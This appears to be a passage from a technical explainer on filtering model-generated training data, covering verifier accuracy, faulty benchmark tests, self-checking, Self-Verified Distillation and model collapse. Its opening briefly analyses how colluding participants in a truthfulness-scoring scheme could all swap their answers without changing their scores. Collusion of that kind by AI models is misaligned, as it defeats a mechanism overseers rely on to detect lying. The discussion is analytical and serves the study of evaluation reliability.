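where B measures how much the beliefs can vary, ε is the most that a participant could gain by lying, k is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With B = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and four possible answers, it comes to about 626 participants and as many experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so its success doesn't follow from this guarantee.

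The theorems also don't cover collusion, because they consider only one participant lying at a time. If all the participants swap "correct" and "incorrect", and the expert has learned to expect this, their answers predict one another exactly as well as before, so the scores don't change. Qiu, Carroll and Allen acknowledge that collusion needs more research.

Shared mistakes can have the same effect without any intent to deceive. In the theory, an honest answer is whatever the participant privately arrived at, true or not. If three of four models believe that 3 × 12 is 38, each of their answers helps the expert predict the other two, and the model that answers 36 may get the lowest score. The risk is greatest when the participants are copies of one model or learned from similar data, since they are then likely to make the same mistakes.

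## Checking generated examples before training on them

Developers who train a model on generated solutions usually check each solution first and discard the ones that fail. Even when most of the generated solutions are wrong, most of those that pass can be correct. The proportion that are correct depends on both the quality of the check and how often the generator was right to begin with. A check that works well on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where the generator is right less often.

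The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. A model writes several candidate solutions to each problem.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each candidate. It can be a program, a proof checker, a person or a model, including the model that wrote the candidates.
3. The developer keeps the accepted candidates, or one of them per problem.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on what is left.

The idea of checking generated examples before training on them comes from rejection sampling, which statisticians have used since the middle of the twentieth century. To sample from a difficult distribution, they draw from an easier one and throw away some of the draws. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues used a similar procedure in their Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) to improve a model's reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to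 the correct final answer, then repeated the process. STaR required a set of correct answers to check against, which much of the later work tries to do without.

### How accurate the kept solutions are

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, a the share of correct candidates that pass the check, and b the share of wrong candidates that pass. The share of correct solutions among those that pass is then:

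pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a verifier passes 80% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, 1,000 candidates include 300 correct ones, of which 240 pass, and 700 wrong ones, of which 70 pass. About 77% of the candidates that pass are correct. If the verifier's pass rates stay the same on harder problems, where the generator is right only 5% of the time, 40 correct candidates and 95 wrong ones pass, so only about 30% of those that pass are correct.

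The check multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by a/b, which is 8 in this example. A generator that is right 5% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 19. Reaching 90% accuracy, or odds of 9 to 1, would require a/b to be 171. A verifier that passes 80% of correct solutions would then have to pass fewer than one in 200 incorrect ones.

The verifier's overall accuracy hides this problem. On the harder problems, its verdicts are right 89.5% of the time, but rejecting everything would be right 95% of the time. A developer needs to measure a and b separately, on problems as hard as the ones in the training data.

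Generating more candidates doesn't improve the proportion of correct ones, and it can add wrong solutions to the training data for problems that the model never solves. If each wrong candidate has an independent 10% chance of passing the check, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will pass. A developer who keeps one accepted solution per problem would then have a wrong example for more than half of these problems.

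### Why repeating a check may not help

Running the check three times and keeping only solutions that pass every time seems an easy remedy. If the verifier's errors are independent across runs, 51% of correct solutions pass all three checks, but only 0.1% of wrong ones do. In that case, even if the generator is right only 5% of the time, 96% of the solutions kept are correct.

If the verifier makes the same errors each time, three checks achieve no more than one. They can make the data worse if only its errors on wrong candidates repeat. Suppose the verifier rejects correct candidates at random but always accepts the same 10% of wrong ones. Three checks then cut the share of correct candidates that pass to 51% without removing any more wrong ones, so the accuracy of the kept solutions falls from 30% to 21%.

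When a model judges the same solution several times, its errors seem to be closer to shared than to independent. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, asked Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, to judge solutions to 60 competition-style maths problems. A stronger model that had the correct answers provided the reference verdicts. With one of four prompts, a single verdict was right 86.7% of the time, and so was the majority of three. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 95% of the time. Sixty problems is a small sample, but with the other three prompts the majority's accuracy was also within about a percentage point of a single verdict's.

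Checks that look for different faults are more promising. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports little overlap between several verification methods and an improvement from combining them. A program that recalculates the arithmetic and a model that reads the argument will probably miss different mistakes. A trust function could add further evidence. The number of checks matters less than whether a wrong solution that passes one is likely to fail another.

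### What each kind of verifier establishes

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by the rules of a formal logic. It almost never accepts an invalid proof, so b is close to zero for the statement being proved. But it doesn't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem. For example, a proof that 12 + 3 − 7 = 8 is valid, even though that equation misstates the pencil problem.

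Program tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they show only that the code works on those inputs. A function that always returns 29 passes if the only test is Maya's three boxes of pencils, but it fails if there is also a test where she has four boxes.

Comparing final answers takes the least work of any check when the correct answers are available. It doesn't check the reasoning, so if the correct answer is 29, it accepts the solution "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 7 = 29". How often it accepts faulty reasoning depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess. If a model can work out 10% of the questions in a test and guesses the rest, with four options per question, it guesses another 22.5% correctly, and only 31% of the accepted solutions contain sound reasoning. In the AIME competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess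 succeeds once in a thousand attempts, so 99% of the same model's accepted solutions would contain sound reasoning.

A faulty method that happens to work on many problems will pass a check of final answers much more often than a blind guess will. Some bad reasoning in the training data may be tolerable if the developer only wants to elicit correct final answers, but if the aim is a model that grades every step, solutions that reach the right answer by a faulty method are systematic mistakes. When no correct answers are available and the developer compares candidate solutions with one another instead, the check has the weaknesses of a majority vote.

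A model judge can assess almost any text, including proofs in ordinary language and explanations with no single correct form. Its approval shows only that it found no fault. Both a and b depend on the model, the prompt and the subject, so a judge tested on one kind of problem may do much worse on another.

### When the tests are wrong

Even tests written by programmers can be unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to existing software and hidden tests grade the result. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. A separate review, which assigned five experienced software engineers to each of the same tasks,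 found 249, or 34.1%.

Some of the tests required details that the task description didn't mention, so working solutions failed. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions passed. Some task descriptions were also misleading.

In a training pipeline, overly strict tests lower a because they reject some correct solutions, and they favour solutions that match the original programmer's choices. Tests with gaps raise b and let wrong solutions into the training data. The engineers identified such gaps as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review did so in only 4.1%. A developer who relies on agents to audit tests may therefore miss many of the faults that let wrong solutions through. Both reviews could also have undercounted the faulty tasks, because neither examined the 445 tasks that the automated filter hadn't flagged.

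OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. SWE-Bench Pro has similar problems, and OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation. Overly strict tests are a particular problem when eliciting hidden abilities on difficult tasks, because they can make a model seem to lack an ability it has.

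### Where models judge better than they produce

When a model checks its own answers, the filter can only help if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them. The amount by which it is better is called the generation-verification gap. One way to measure it is to subtract the accuracy of all the model's answers from the accuracy of those that pass its own check:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p

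Suppose a verifier passes a fraction a of correct answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. If a equals b, filtering with the verifier doesn't change the share of answers that are correct. The gain from filtering also depends on the difficulty of the task. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, filtering raises the share of correct answers by 47 percentage points for a generator that is right 30% of the time, 25 points for one that is right 5% of the time, and only 4 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

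*Mind the Gap* reports a gap on GSM8K and MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, for medium-sized and large models but not for small ones. A gap in mathematics is plausible because many problems, like the Countdown puzzles, are easier to check than to solve. There is also evidence of a gap in code. In an experiment in *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), a model got worse at programming when it trained on its own unfiltered solutions and better when it trained only on those it had accepted as correct.

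For factual recall, the results conflict. *Mind the Gap* describes the gap as mostly absent in information retrieval. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a clear gap when they fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they asked each model to state the facts and separately to judge true and false versions of them. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. At some points recognition was well above chance while recall was near zero. With enough training, the gap usually closed. Further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

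Commercial models showed a similar pattern when asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither state nor recognise the most obscure facts, could recognise but not state some better-documented ones, and could do both with the best-documented ones. The gap between recognising a fact and stating it therefore seems to depend on how often the fact appears in the training text.

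The conflict may also come from the source of the wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether models could reject false answers that someone else had supplied. A model that filters its own output has to reject false answers that it produced itself, which is probably harder. If a model says that London is the capital of France, the same association may lead it to accept that answer when it checks. So a gap measured on other people's mistakes can overstate how well self-checking would work.

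Davidson and colleagues also took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on sentences that gave a new answer to the same question. When asked to state the fact, the models gave the new answer, but they still accepted both the old answer and the new one as correct. A filter based on such a model would pass outdated answers written by another model, which could affect generated data about facts that change over time.

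Repeated training can use up the gap. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with a simple pair of equations. They measure the model's performance by its uncertainty, the average of −log p for its answers, and compare ordinary answers with those that the model selects through its own judgements. If Uₛ is the uncertainty of the ordinary answers and Uᵥ that of the selected ones, then in the simplest version of the model:

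dUₛ/dt = −αk(Uₛ − Uᵥ)

dUᵥ/dt = −βk(Uₛ − Uᵥ)

Here k sets the overall speed of training, and α is larger than β because ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones. The gap between their uncertainties therefore shrinks exponentially, and so do the gains. A larger initial gap leads to a better final result. If α is twice β, and uncertainty starts at 1.0 for ordinary answers and 0.7 for selected ones, both end at 0.4. If the selected answers start at 0.9 instead, both end at 0.8.

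The curves Sun and colleagues measured in several models roughly follow this pattern. But uncertainty measures how confident a model is, not whether it is correct, so the model that learned to answer 0 to unrelated questions would appear to have improved. The theory is more useful for explaining why gains level off than for predicting how accurate a model will become.

### Self-Verified Distillation

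Lee and Liang's method runs the whole pipeline without gold labels in the training data. They applied it to Qwen3 models that had already gone through post-training, using about 88,000 questions in maths, science and programming. The questions came with answers, which the researchers discarded. For each question, the model writes up to eight solutions and checks each one in three ways:

1. For cycle consistency, it reads only the solution, guesses what question it answers, and compares that guess with the real question. This should catch solutions to a different problem.
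2. For factual accuracy, it looks for false claims, calculation errors and faulty logic.
3. For correctness, it works out its own reference solution and accepts the candidate only if it is complete and at least 95% correct.

The model repeats each check up to five times, and a solution must pass every time. Guessing the question and comparing the guess with the original takes two calls to the model, so checking one solution can take 20 calls. If several solutions to a question pass, the researchers keep the first.

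Requiring 15 favourable verdicts removes solutions that the model judges inconsistently. If the verdicts were independent, a wrong solution that passed each check 80% of the time would pass all 15 only 3.5% of the time. A correct solution that passed each check 95% of the time would pass all 15 only 46% of the time, so the method needs several candidates. A wrong solution that the model judges correct every time would still pass.

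The results below are for Qwen3-4B, with eight candidates and five repetitions. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly at the first attempt.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unfiltered solutions | Trained on verified solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| HMMT (maths) | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
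| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

Training on verified solutions raised the model's scores by an average of 8.4 percentage points on the two maths tests, 5.6 on the two science tests and 4.2 on the two code tests. The larger gains in the paper's abstract are sums over the two tests in each subject. Training on unfiltered solutions also helped in maths and science, though the mistakes in them may still have done harm. Even the "unfiltered" set excluded incomplete solutions and those without a final answer, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers.

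The benefit of filtering was clearest in code. Lee and Liang tried nine combinations of candidate and repetition counts in each subject. In code, all nine gave better average results than unfiltered data, compared with eight in maths and only four in science, where the other five did worse. The results also varied irregularly between settings. With eight candidates, increasing the repetitions from three to five raised the AIME score from 61.0% to 69.3% but barely changed the HMMT score. Ten percentage points on AIME is only three problems, so some of the best result is probably luck.

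A simpler check, which asks the model whether a solution is correct, gave an average gain of 4.9 points in maths, compared with 8.4 for the full procedure. Lee and Liang attribute the difference to the structure of the checks. That is plausible, but the simpler check used only five calls per solution, while the full procedure used up to 20, so the extra calls could explain some or all of the difference.

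Keeping every accepted solution, instead of only the first for each question, also reduced the gain to 4.9 points, probably in part because easy questions have more accepted solutions and so count more in training. A filter affects which problems the model trains on as well as how many of its examples are correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found something similar when their trust functions selected easier chess puzzles. Lee and Liang don't report how many solutions passed or what share of those were correct, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing mistakes.

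The other model sizes gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B gained 4.6 points in maths, 2.7 in science and 5.0 in code, while Qwen3-0.6B gained 3.2, 4.4 and 2.1. However, the smaller model's science gain came entirely from GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test, where it improved from 16.7% to 26.4%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model may have learned little more than to give an answer in the right format.

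The researchers also applied the same checks when the original model answered test questions. With up to 168 calls per question, the original Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% on AIME and 45.3% on HMMT, about the same as the trained model scored with one call. The improvement from training seems to be mostly elicitation, because the original model could already reach that level by generating and checking enough solutions. The researchers still relied on some gold labels, because they used separate benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

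### How close self-checking comes to gold labels

Qi and colleagues compared a model's own verdicts with correct labels in a more controlled setting, using Knights and Knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. A program can determine the answer exactly, and the puzzles get harder with more people.

The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The researchers labelled a solution correct if enough of its verdicts were favourable, labelled it wrong if enough were unfavourable, and discarded it otherwise. They then trained the model to prefer the solutions labelled correct to those labelled wrong. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B.

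| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | Average over all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own verdicts on 2–3 people | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Correct labels on 2–3 people | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Own verdicts on 2–3, then on 4–5 | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Correct labels on 2–3, then own verdicts on 4–5 | 80.3 | 53.7 | 22.9 | 48.0 |
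| Own verdicts on 2–3, then correct labels on 4–5 | 80.8 | 60.9 | 29.8 | 53.3 |
| Correct labels on 2–3, then on 4–5 | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

After one round of training, the model's own verdicts produced about 60% of the improvement that correct labels did. The gap between the two was about 6 points after one round of each and 8.5 after two. Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points, but the 13-point figure compares one round of self-checking with two rounds of correct labels.

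In the rows that combine both kinds of label, correct labels on the harder puzzles gave the same average result whether the first round had used the model's own verdicts or correct labels. Using correct labels on the easier puzzles and then the model's own verdicts on the harder ones did much worse. This suggests that the model could supply its own labels where it was already fairly good, but needed help elsewhere. The results also seem to conflict with a prediction from Sun and colleagues' theory that a limited amount of outside data helps about equally at any stage, though this isn't a clean test because the correct labels applied to different puzzles in the two cases.

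The filter was surprisingly weak. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. If the model solves 62% of the puzzles with two or three people, the formula implies that only 67% of the accepted solutions are correct. For puzzles with six to eight people, filtering at the same pass rates would raise accuracy from about 10% to 12%. Training on such poor data still improved the model, which suggests that many of the wrong verdicts were scattered mistakes and that the model needed little information to do better.

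After one round of training, the model accepted 31 of the 50 correct solutions and only 9 of the wrong ones. It now solved about 71% of the easier puzzles, so by the formula, 89% of the solutions it accepted for those puzzles would be correct. Training had made the model better at both solving puzzles and checking solutions, which helps explain why further rounds kept improving it. Three rounds on the easier puzzles raised its average score to 44.1%.

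The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, could barely tell correct solutions from wrong ones, accepting 16 of 50 correct ones and 15 of 50 wrong ones. Its average score rose from 7.8% to 8.4% with the strictest filter and fell with the other three. Correct labels raised the average to 12.5%, but the score on puzzles with six to eight people stayed at about 1%, so the model probably lacked the ability that training was meant to elicit there.

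Larger models did better when they could revise their solutions. In this version, the model explains what is wrong with a solution, writes a new one, and learns to prefer the new one if its own check rejected the original and accepts the revision. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for a single round with correct labels. In one revision, the 4B model corrected 27 of 100 solutions and made 12 correct ones wrong. The 1B model made nearly as many solutions wrong as it corrected.

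Training mostly made the 4B model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes. After three rounds, the share it solved on the first attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. This is a good result for elicitation, but it is also evidence that self-checking alone isn't enough to teach a model to solve puzzles it couldn't solve before.

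### When a model judges its own work

A model judge has self-preference if it rates its own answers more highly than equally good answers from another model. Suppose two models are each right 30% of the time, and one of them judges both models' answers. It accepts 80% of correct answers from either model, but 30% of its own wrong answers and only 10% of the other model's. The judge's own answers then make up 59% of the accepted data, and only 53% of them are correct, compared with 77% of the accepted answers from the other model.

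When the judge wrote all the candidates, a general preference for its own style does less harm. If it raises a and b in the same proportion, the accuracy of the kept answers doesn't change. The serious problem is a mistake that affects both the model's writing and its judging, because asking for a fresh verdict or hiding the author's name won't reveal it. A judge from another model family might reveal it, unless that judge makes the same mistake.

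Models don't always favour their own work. Davidson and colleagues cite research in which models preferred a stronger model's outputs to their own, and Gemma 3 4B rejected nearly half of the correct puzzle solutions it judged. A developer can test for self-preference on problems with gold labels by giving the judge wrong answers from itself and from other models and comparing how many of each it accepts. The wrong answers need to be about equally convincing, or differences in quality will look like self-preference. Lee and Liang warn that training on self-selected solutions can make a model fit its own verifier's preferences more closely, which could increase the bias in later rounds.

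### Tasks with no agreed check

The filter formula assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. For an essay or a question about values, people may disagree about which answers should pass, so there are no agreed numbers for a and b. Davidson and colleagues distinguish an aesthetic form of the generation-verification gap, in which someone can recognise excellent writing without being able to produce it. They note that this quality is hard to measure objectively.

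A judge can still apply written criteria to such work, but the criteria determine what the model learns. Lee and Liang prompt the judge to reject answers that lack detail. This is sensible for maths solutions, but for letters or poems it would favour long ones whether or not they were better. If several judges use the same prompt, they can agree on how to apply the criteria even when the criteria are bad.

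Qi and colleagues tried self-checking on a collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions. Gemma 3 4B improved by only 1.6 points on MATH500, a sample of problems from MATH, and by 2.9 on word problems that involve tables. The researchers suspect that the judge couldn't distinguish sound solutions from merely plausible ones when many kinds of answer were possible, but they acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of using different training questions.

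There may also have been less to elicit on maths than on the puzzles. Before training, the model solved 75.8% of the MATH500 problems at the first attempt and 93.8% at least once in 32 attempts, a difference of 18 points, compared with 47 points on the puzzles. The model's verdicts were also correct more often on maths solutions (81–89%) than on puzzle solutions (53–60%). The small gain on maths is therefore weak evidence about how well self-checking works on open-ended tasks.

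Developers can sometimes check part of an open-ended answer. In a research report, a program can confirm that the cited papers exist and rerun the calculations, and people can review a sample of the arguments. These checks can remove invented references and arithmetic errors, but they can't show that the conclusion follows from the evidence. A model trained only on reports that pass them may learn to include more references and calculations without arguing any better.

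## Errors over repeated rounds of training

When a model trains on generated data and then generates the data for the next round, errors can build up. Without real data or checking, the model gradually stops giving rare answers, and some of its mistakes become permanent. Researchers call this model collapse. Keeping the original data limits the damage. A good verifier can reverse it, but a biased one pushes the model towards the verifier's own errors. Elicitation often takes only a few rounds, so the choice of examples usually matters more than the slow build-up of random error.

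### The simplest case

Suppose the real data follows a normal distribution with variance σ², and the "model" is just an estimated mean and variance. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw n values from the real distribution and calculate their mean and variance.
2. Draw n new values from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the new values, and repeat from step 2.

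The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small by an average factor of 1 − 1/n. Each round applies this factor again:

expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t · σ²

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds. A few runs with much higher remaining variance raise that average, and the median is about 13%.

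The estimated mean also drifts, because each round adds a random error. After 100 rounds, its expected squared distance from the true mean is 63% of σ², the same amount the variance has lost. The model ends up with a narrow distribution around the wrong centre. Later rounds can't correct this because they don't use the original data.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average error in each round, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that the variance still converges to zero.

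### Lost answers and entrenched mistakes

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) follows the same process for a normal distribution and for a coin toss, using 100 samples per round. The coin toss is more like a language model choosing between answers. Suppose a model uses an unusual but correct method in 2% of its solutions, and the next model learns from 100 of them. There is a 13% chance that none of the 100 uses the method. If so, the next model's estimate of its probability is zero, and the method can't return. If the method survives, its share might be 1% or 4%, and the next round samples from that new share. After about five rounds, the method is more likely than not to have disappeared.

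The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. A mistake's share of the answers stays the same on average, so the process favours neither right nor wrong answers. But the share changes randomly from round to round until only one answer is left. A mistake that starts at 10% has a 90% chance of disappearing and a 10% chance of becoming the only answer. Majority-vote rewards, by contrast, always reinforce the most common answer.

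If p is the probability of one answer, p(1 − p) measures the remaining variety, and its expected value shrinks by the same factor of 1 − 1/n each round. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) extends the analysis to distributions over many possible tokens. A real language model probably loses answers more slowly than the coin, because what it learns from one problem affects others. It can still give some probability to a method missing from its latest training set.

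### Replacing real data or adding to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They considered what would happen to language models once much of the text online came from earlier models, and found that training indiscriminately on generated content causes irreversible defects. They had introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023.

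In the worst version of this process, generated data replaces the real data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that accumulating generated data alongside the real data is more realistic. In linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round replaces the data, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulates.

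The reason is easiest to see when a model estimates only a mean and the variance is known. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the round 1 error, which in every row comes from fitting the model once to n real examples.

| Training data in round k | Error added in round k | Total after 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| n new generated examples | 1 | 100 | None |
| k × n new generated examples | 1/k | 5.2 | None |
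| 2^(k−1) × n new generated examples | 1/2^(k−1) | 2.0 | 2 |
| All earlier data plus n new generated examples | 1/k² | 1.63 | π²/6 ≈ 1.645 |

In the last row, the new examples make up 1/k of the data in round k, so their random error moves the estimate only 1/k as far and adds only 1/k² as much to the squared error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) discusses the same limit for linear regression. The variance in the last row is also more stable. With n = 100, its expected value settles at 98.4% of the original instead of falling towards zero.

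The third row comes from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which shows that training only on generated data can also keep the error bounded if the amount of data grows fast enough from round to round. But doubling the amount every round soon becomes impractical, since the tenth round needs 512 times as much data as the first.

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded in this example, but the generated data never improves the model. In the last row, the error ends up 64% higher than if the developer had stopped after fitting the real data.

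The finding that accumulating data prevents collapse also depends on assumptions. The real data must stay in the training set, the total amount of data must grow, and the model must be able to represent the true distribution. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the result to maximum-likelihood estimation. Under standard assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided the number of samples is at least some power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and models collapse arbitrarily quickly, even though the same estimation method would find the true distribution given enough real data.

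*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the share of synthetic data shrinks to zero. It disagrees with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* partly because the two papers define collapse differently. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts only errors that grow without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares the mixture with the same amount of purely real data. The synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse* also comes from a different distribution than the real data, so adding more of it doesn't remove the difference. Self-generated labels with systematic mistakes are closer to this case, which may be why Shrivastava and colleagues gained so little from 30,000 of them.

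### Retraining with a biased verifier

None of these results include a check on the generated data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, add a verifier that may itself be wrong. In their version of linear regression, θ* stands for the true weights and θ_c for the verifier's estimate of them. The verifier accepts a generated example with features x and answer y if:

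|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

A smaller r makes the check stricter, and σ_c allows for noise in the answers. The model first learns from real data. In every later round, the model generates new examples, and the researchers refit its weights using only the examples the verifier accepts.

A single round has two effects. The verdicts reduce the random error in the model's weights, but they also pull the weights towards θ_c. The model improves if the first effect is larger, which requires a fairly accurate verifier and enough accepted examples. Over many rounds, the pull wins. If θₖ is the model's estimate after k rounds, then:

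E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling error

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The sampling error disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The distance that shrinks is the distance to the verifier's estimate, so the model reaches the truth only if the verifier is unbiased. A stricter check gets the model to the same place faster.

Suppose the true value of a weight is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. A model that starts at 7 moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then rises towards 1. A model that starts at 10.2 gets worse from the first round, because it was already more accurate than the verifier.

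The simulations matched the theory. One round of training helped when the verifier's bias was small and hurt when it was large. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimates converged to θ_c.

Yi and colleagues then tried image generation. They trained a model on 500 images of handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The verifier, a classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones, kept the 10% that looked most real. They measured quality with FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model's FID fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. Without a verifier, quality declined severely. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality stopped improving early or even declined. The results fit the theory, but the strong verifier had learned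 from 120 times as many real images as the original model, so the experiment mostly shows that a verifier's choices can pass on information from data the model never saw.

The third experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Because the verifier could see the human-written summaries, this setup doesn't test what happens when a verifier is wrong. In the more informative comparison, which used no filtering, the model's score fluctuated around its starting value and didn't collapse. That may not hold for more varied output, because the model always chose the most probable next token, which removes the random sampling that caused the losses in the coin example.

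### When strict checking removes the original error

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) also uses linear regression to study the opposite case, in which the verifier is unbiased but may be too lenient. The model's answers vary randomly around its prediction with standard deviation σ̃, and the verifier accepts any answer within δ of the true value. The model is then refit to the accepted answers.

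Suppose the right answer is 29, the model's answers average 30, and the verifier accepts anything from 27 to 31. If the answers have a standard deviation of 4, the verifier accepts 37% of them, and these average 29.08. The answers are spread widely enough that the verifier accepts nearly as many below 29 as above it. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the verifier accepts 98% of the answers, and these average 29.97. The verifier barely changes the average in this case because the model rarely gives an answer far from 30.

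When the answers vary widely compared with δ, the accepted answers keep only about δ²/(3σ̃²) of the original error, or (δ/σ̃)⁴/9 of its square. Sheen and Zhou prove that the expected squared error after T rounds is at most:

q^T · (initial squared error) + C · dδσ̃/m, with q = (2/9)(δ/σ̃)⁴

Here d is the number of features, m the number of examples generated per round and C a constant. If δ is half of σ̃, q is about 0.014, so each round would remove almost 99% of what remains of the initial squared error. The last term is the sampling error, which doesn't build up from round to round. The theorem requires δ/σ̃ to be below a constant that the paper doesn't specify, the initial squared error to be at most σ̃², and the number of generated examples to be large.

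The initial error shrinks slowly when δ is large compared with σ̃. Sheen and Zhou prove that reducing it by a fixed proportion then takes at least on the order of (δ/σ̃)² rounds. In language models, σ̃ corresponds roughly to sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. A developer who wants a model to correct itself through checking therefore needs varied answers as well as a strict check.

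Stricter checks leave fewer examples to learn from, so they aren't always better. If the original error is much larger than the variation in the model's answers, a strict check also mostly selects questions on which the model was already accurate. Developers often update only some of the model's parameters to save memory. When they do, the errors in the other parameters remain, and making the check stricter can first reduce the total error and then increase it.

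The experiments test a single round of training, so only the proof supports the geometric improvement over many rounds. In simulations with 20 features and 3 million generated examples, checking had the predicted effects. Sheen and Zhou also trained a linear model to rate how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. For example, people gave a rating of about 1.7 to a sentence about a man playing a guitar paired with one about a man playing a trumpet. Intermediate levels of both strictness and randomness gave the best results. However, the verifier compared each generated rating with a human rating of the same pair, so a developer with this verifier could have trained on the human ratings directly.

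### How filtering for quality reduces variety

Even when a verifier approves only good examples, the approved data can leave out much of what a model should learn. Qiao and colleagues analyse this problem for cases where developers judge generated data against a small or unrepresentative set of real data, as a hospital might if it can see only its own patients' data.

Accumulating data doesn't protect variety if every addition comes from the same narrow region. In the earlier example with a normal distribution, accumulating data prevented collapse. When each round adds only the generated examples closest to a target, however, the model's mean converges to the target and its variance converges to zero. The variance shrinks at least as fast as t^(−ψ), up to a constant factor, where t is the number of rounds and ψ is a positive number that depends on the selection.

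Selection can also remove variety much faster than random error does. Keeping the quarter of values closest to the centre of a normal distribution leaves 3.3% of the original variance, while random error with 100 samples removes 1% of the variance per round. Selection removes less variance when examples differ in many independent ways, because they can be close to the target on average and still vary in each respect.

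Qiao and colleagues tested this with image generators. They divided real images among ten parties so that each party's images were unrepresentative of the whole. In each round, the model generated four times as many images as needed, and a selection method chose which to add to the pool of training data. After ten rounds, selecting the images closest to the average reference image gave worse results than random selection on two collections of everyday objects and animals. The FID scores, where lower is better, were 116 compared with 106 on CIFAR-10, and 111 compared with 95 on STL-10. Selection did better than random choice on faces (87 compared with 96), probably because even an unrepresentative set of faces has most of the features that faces share.

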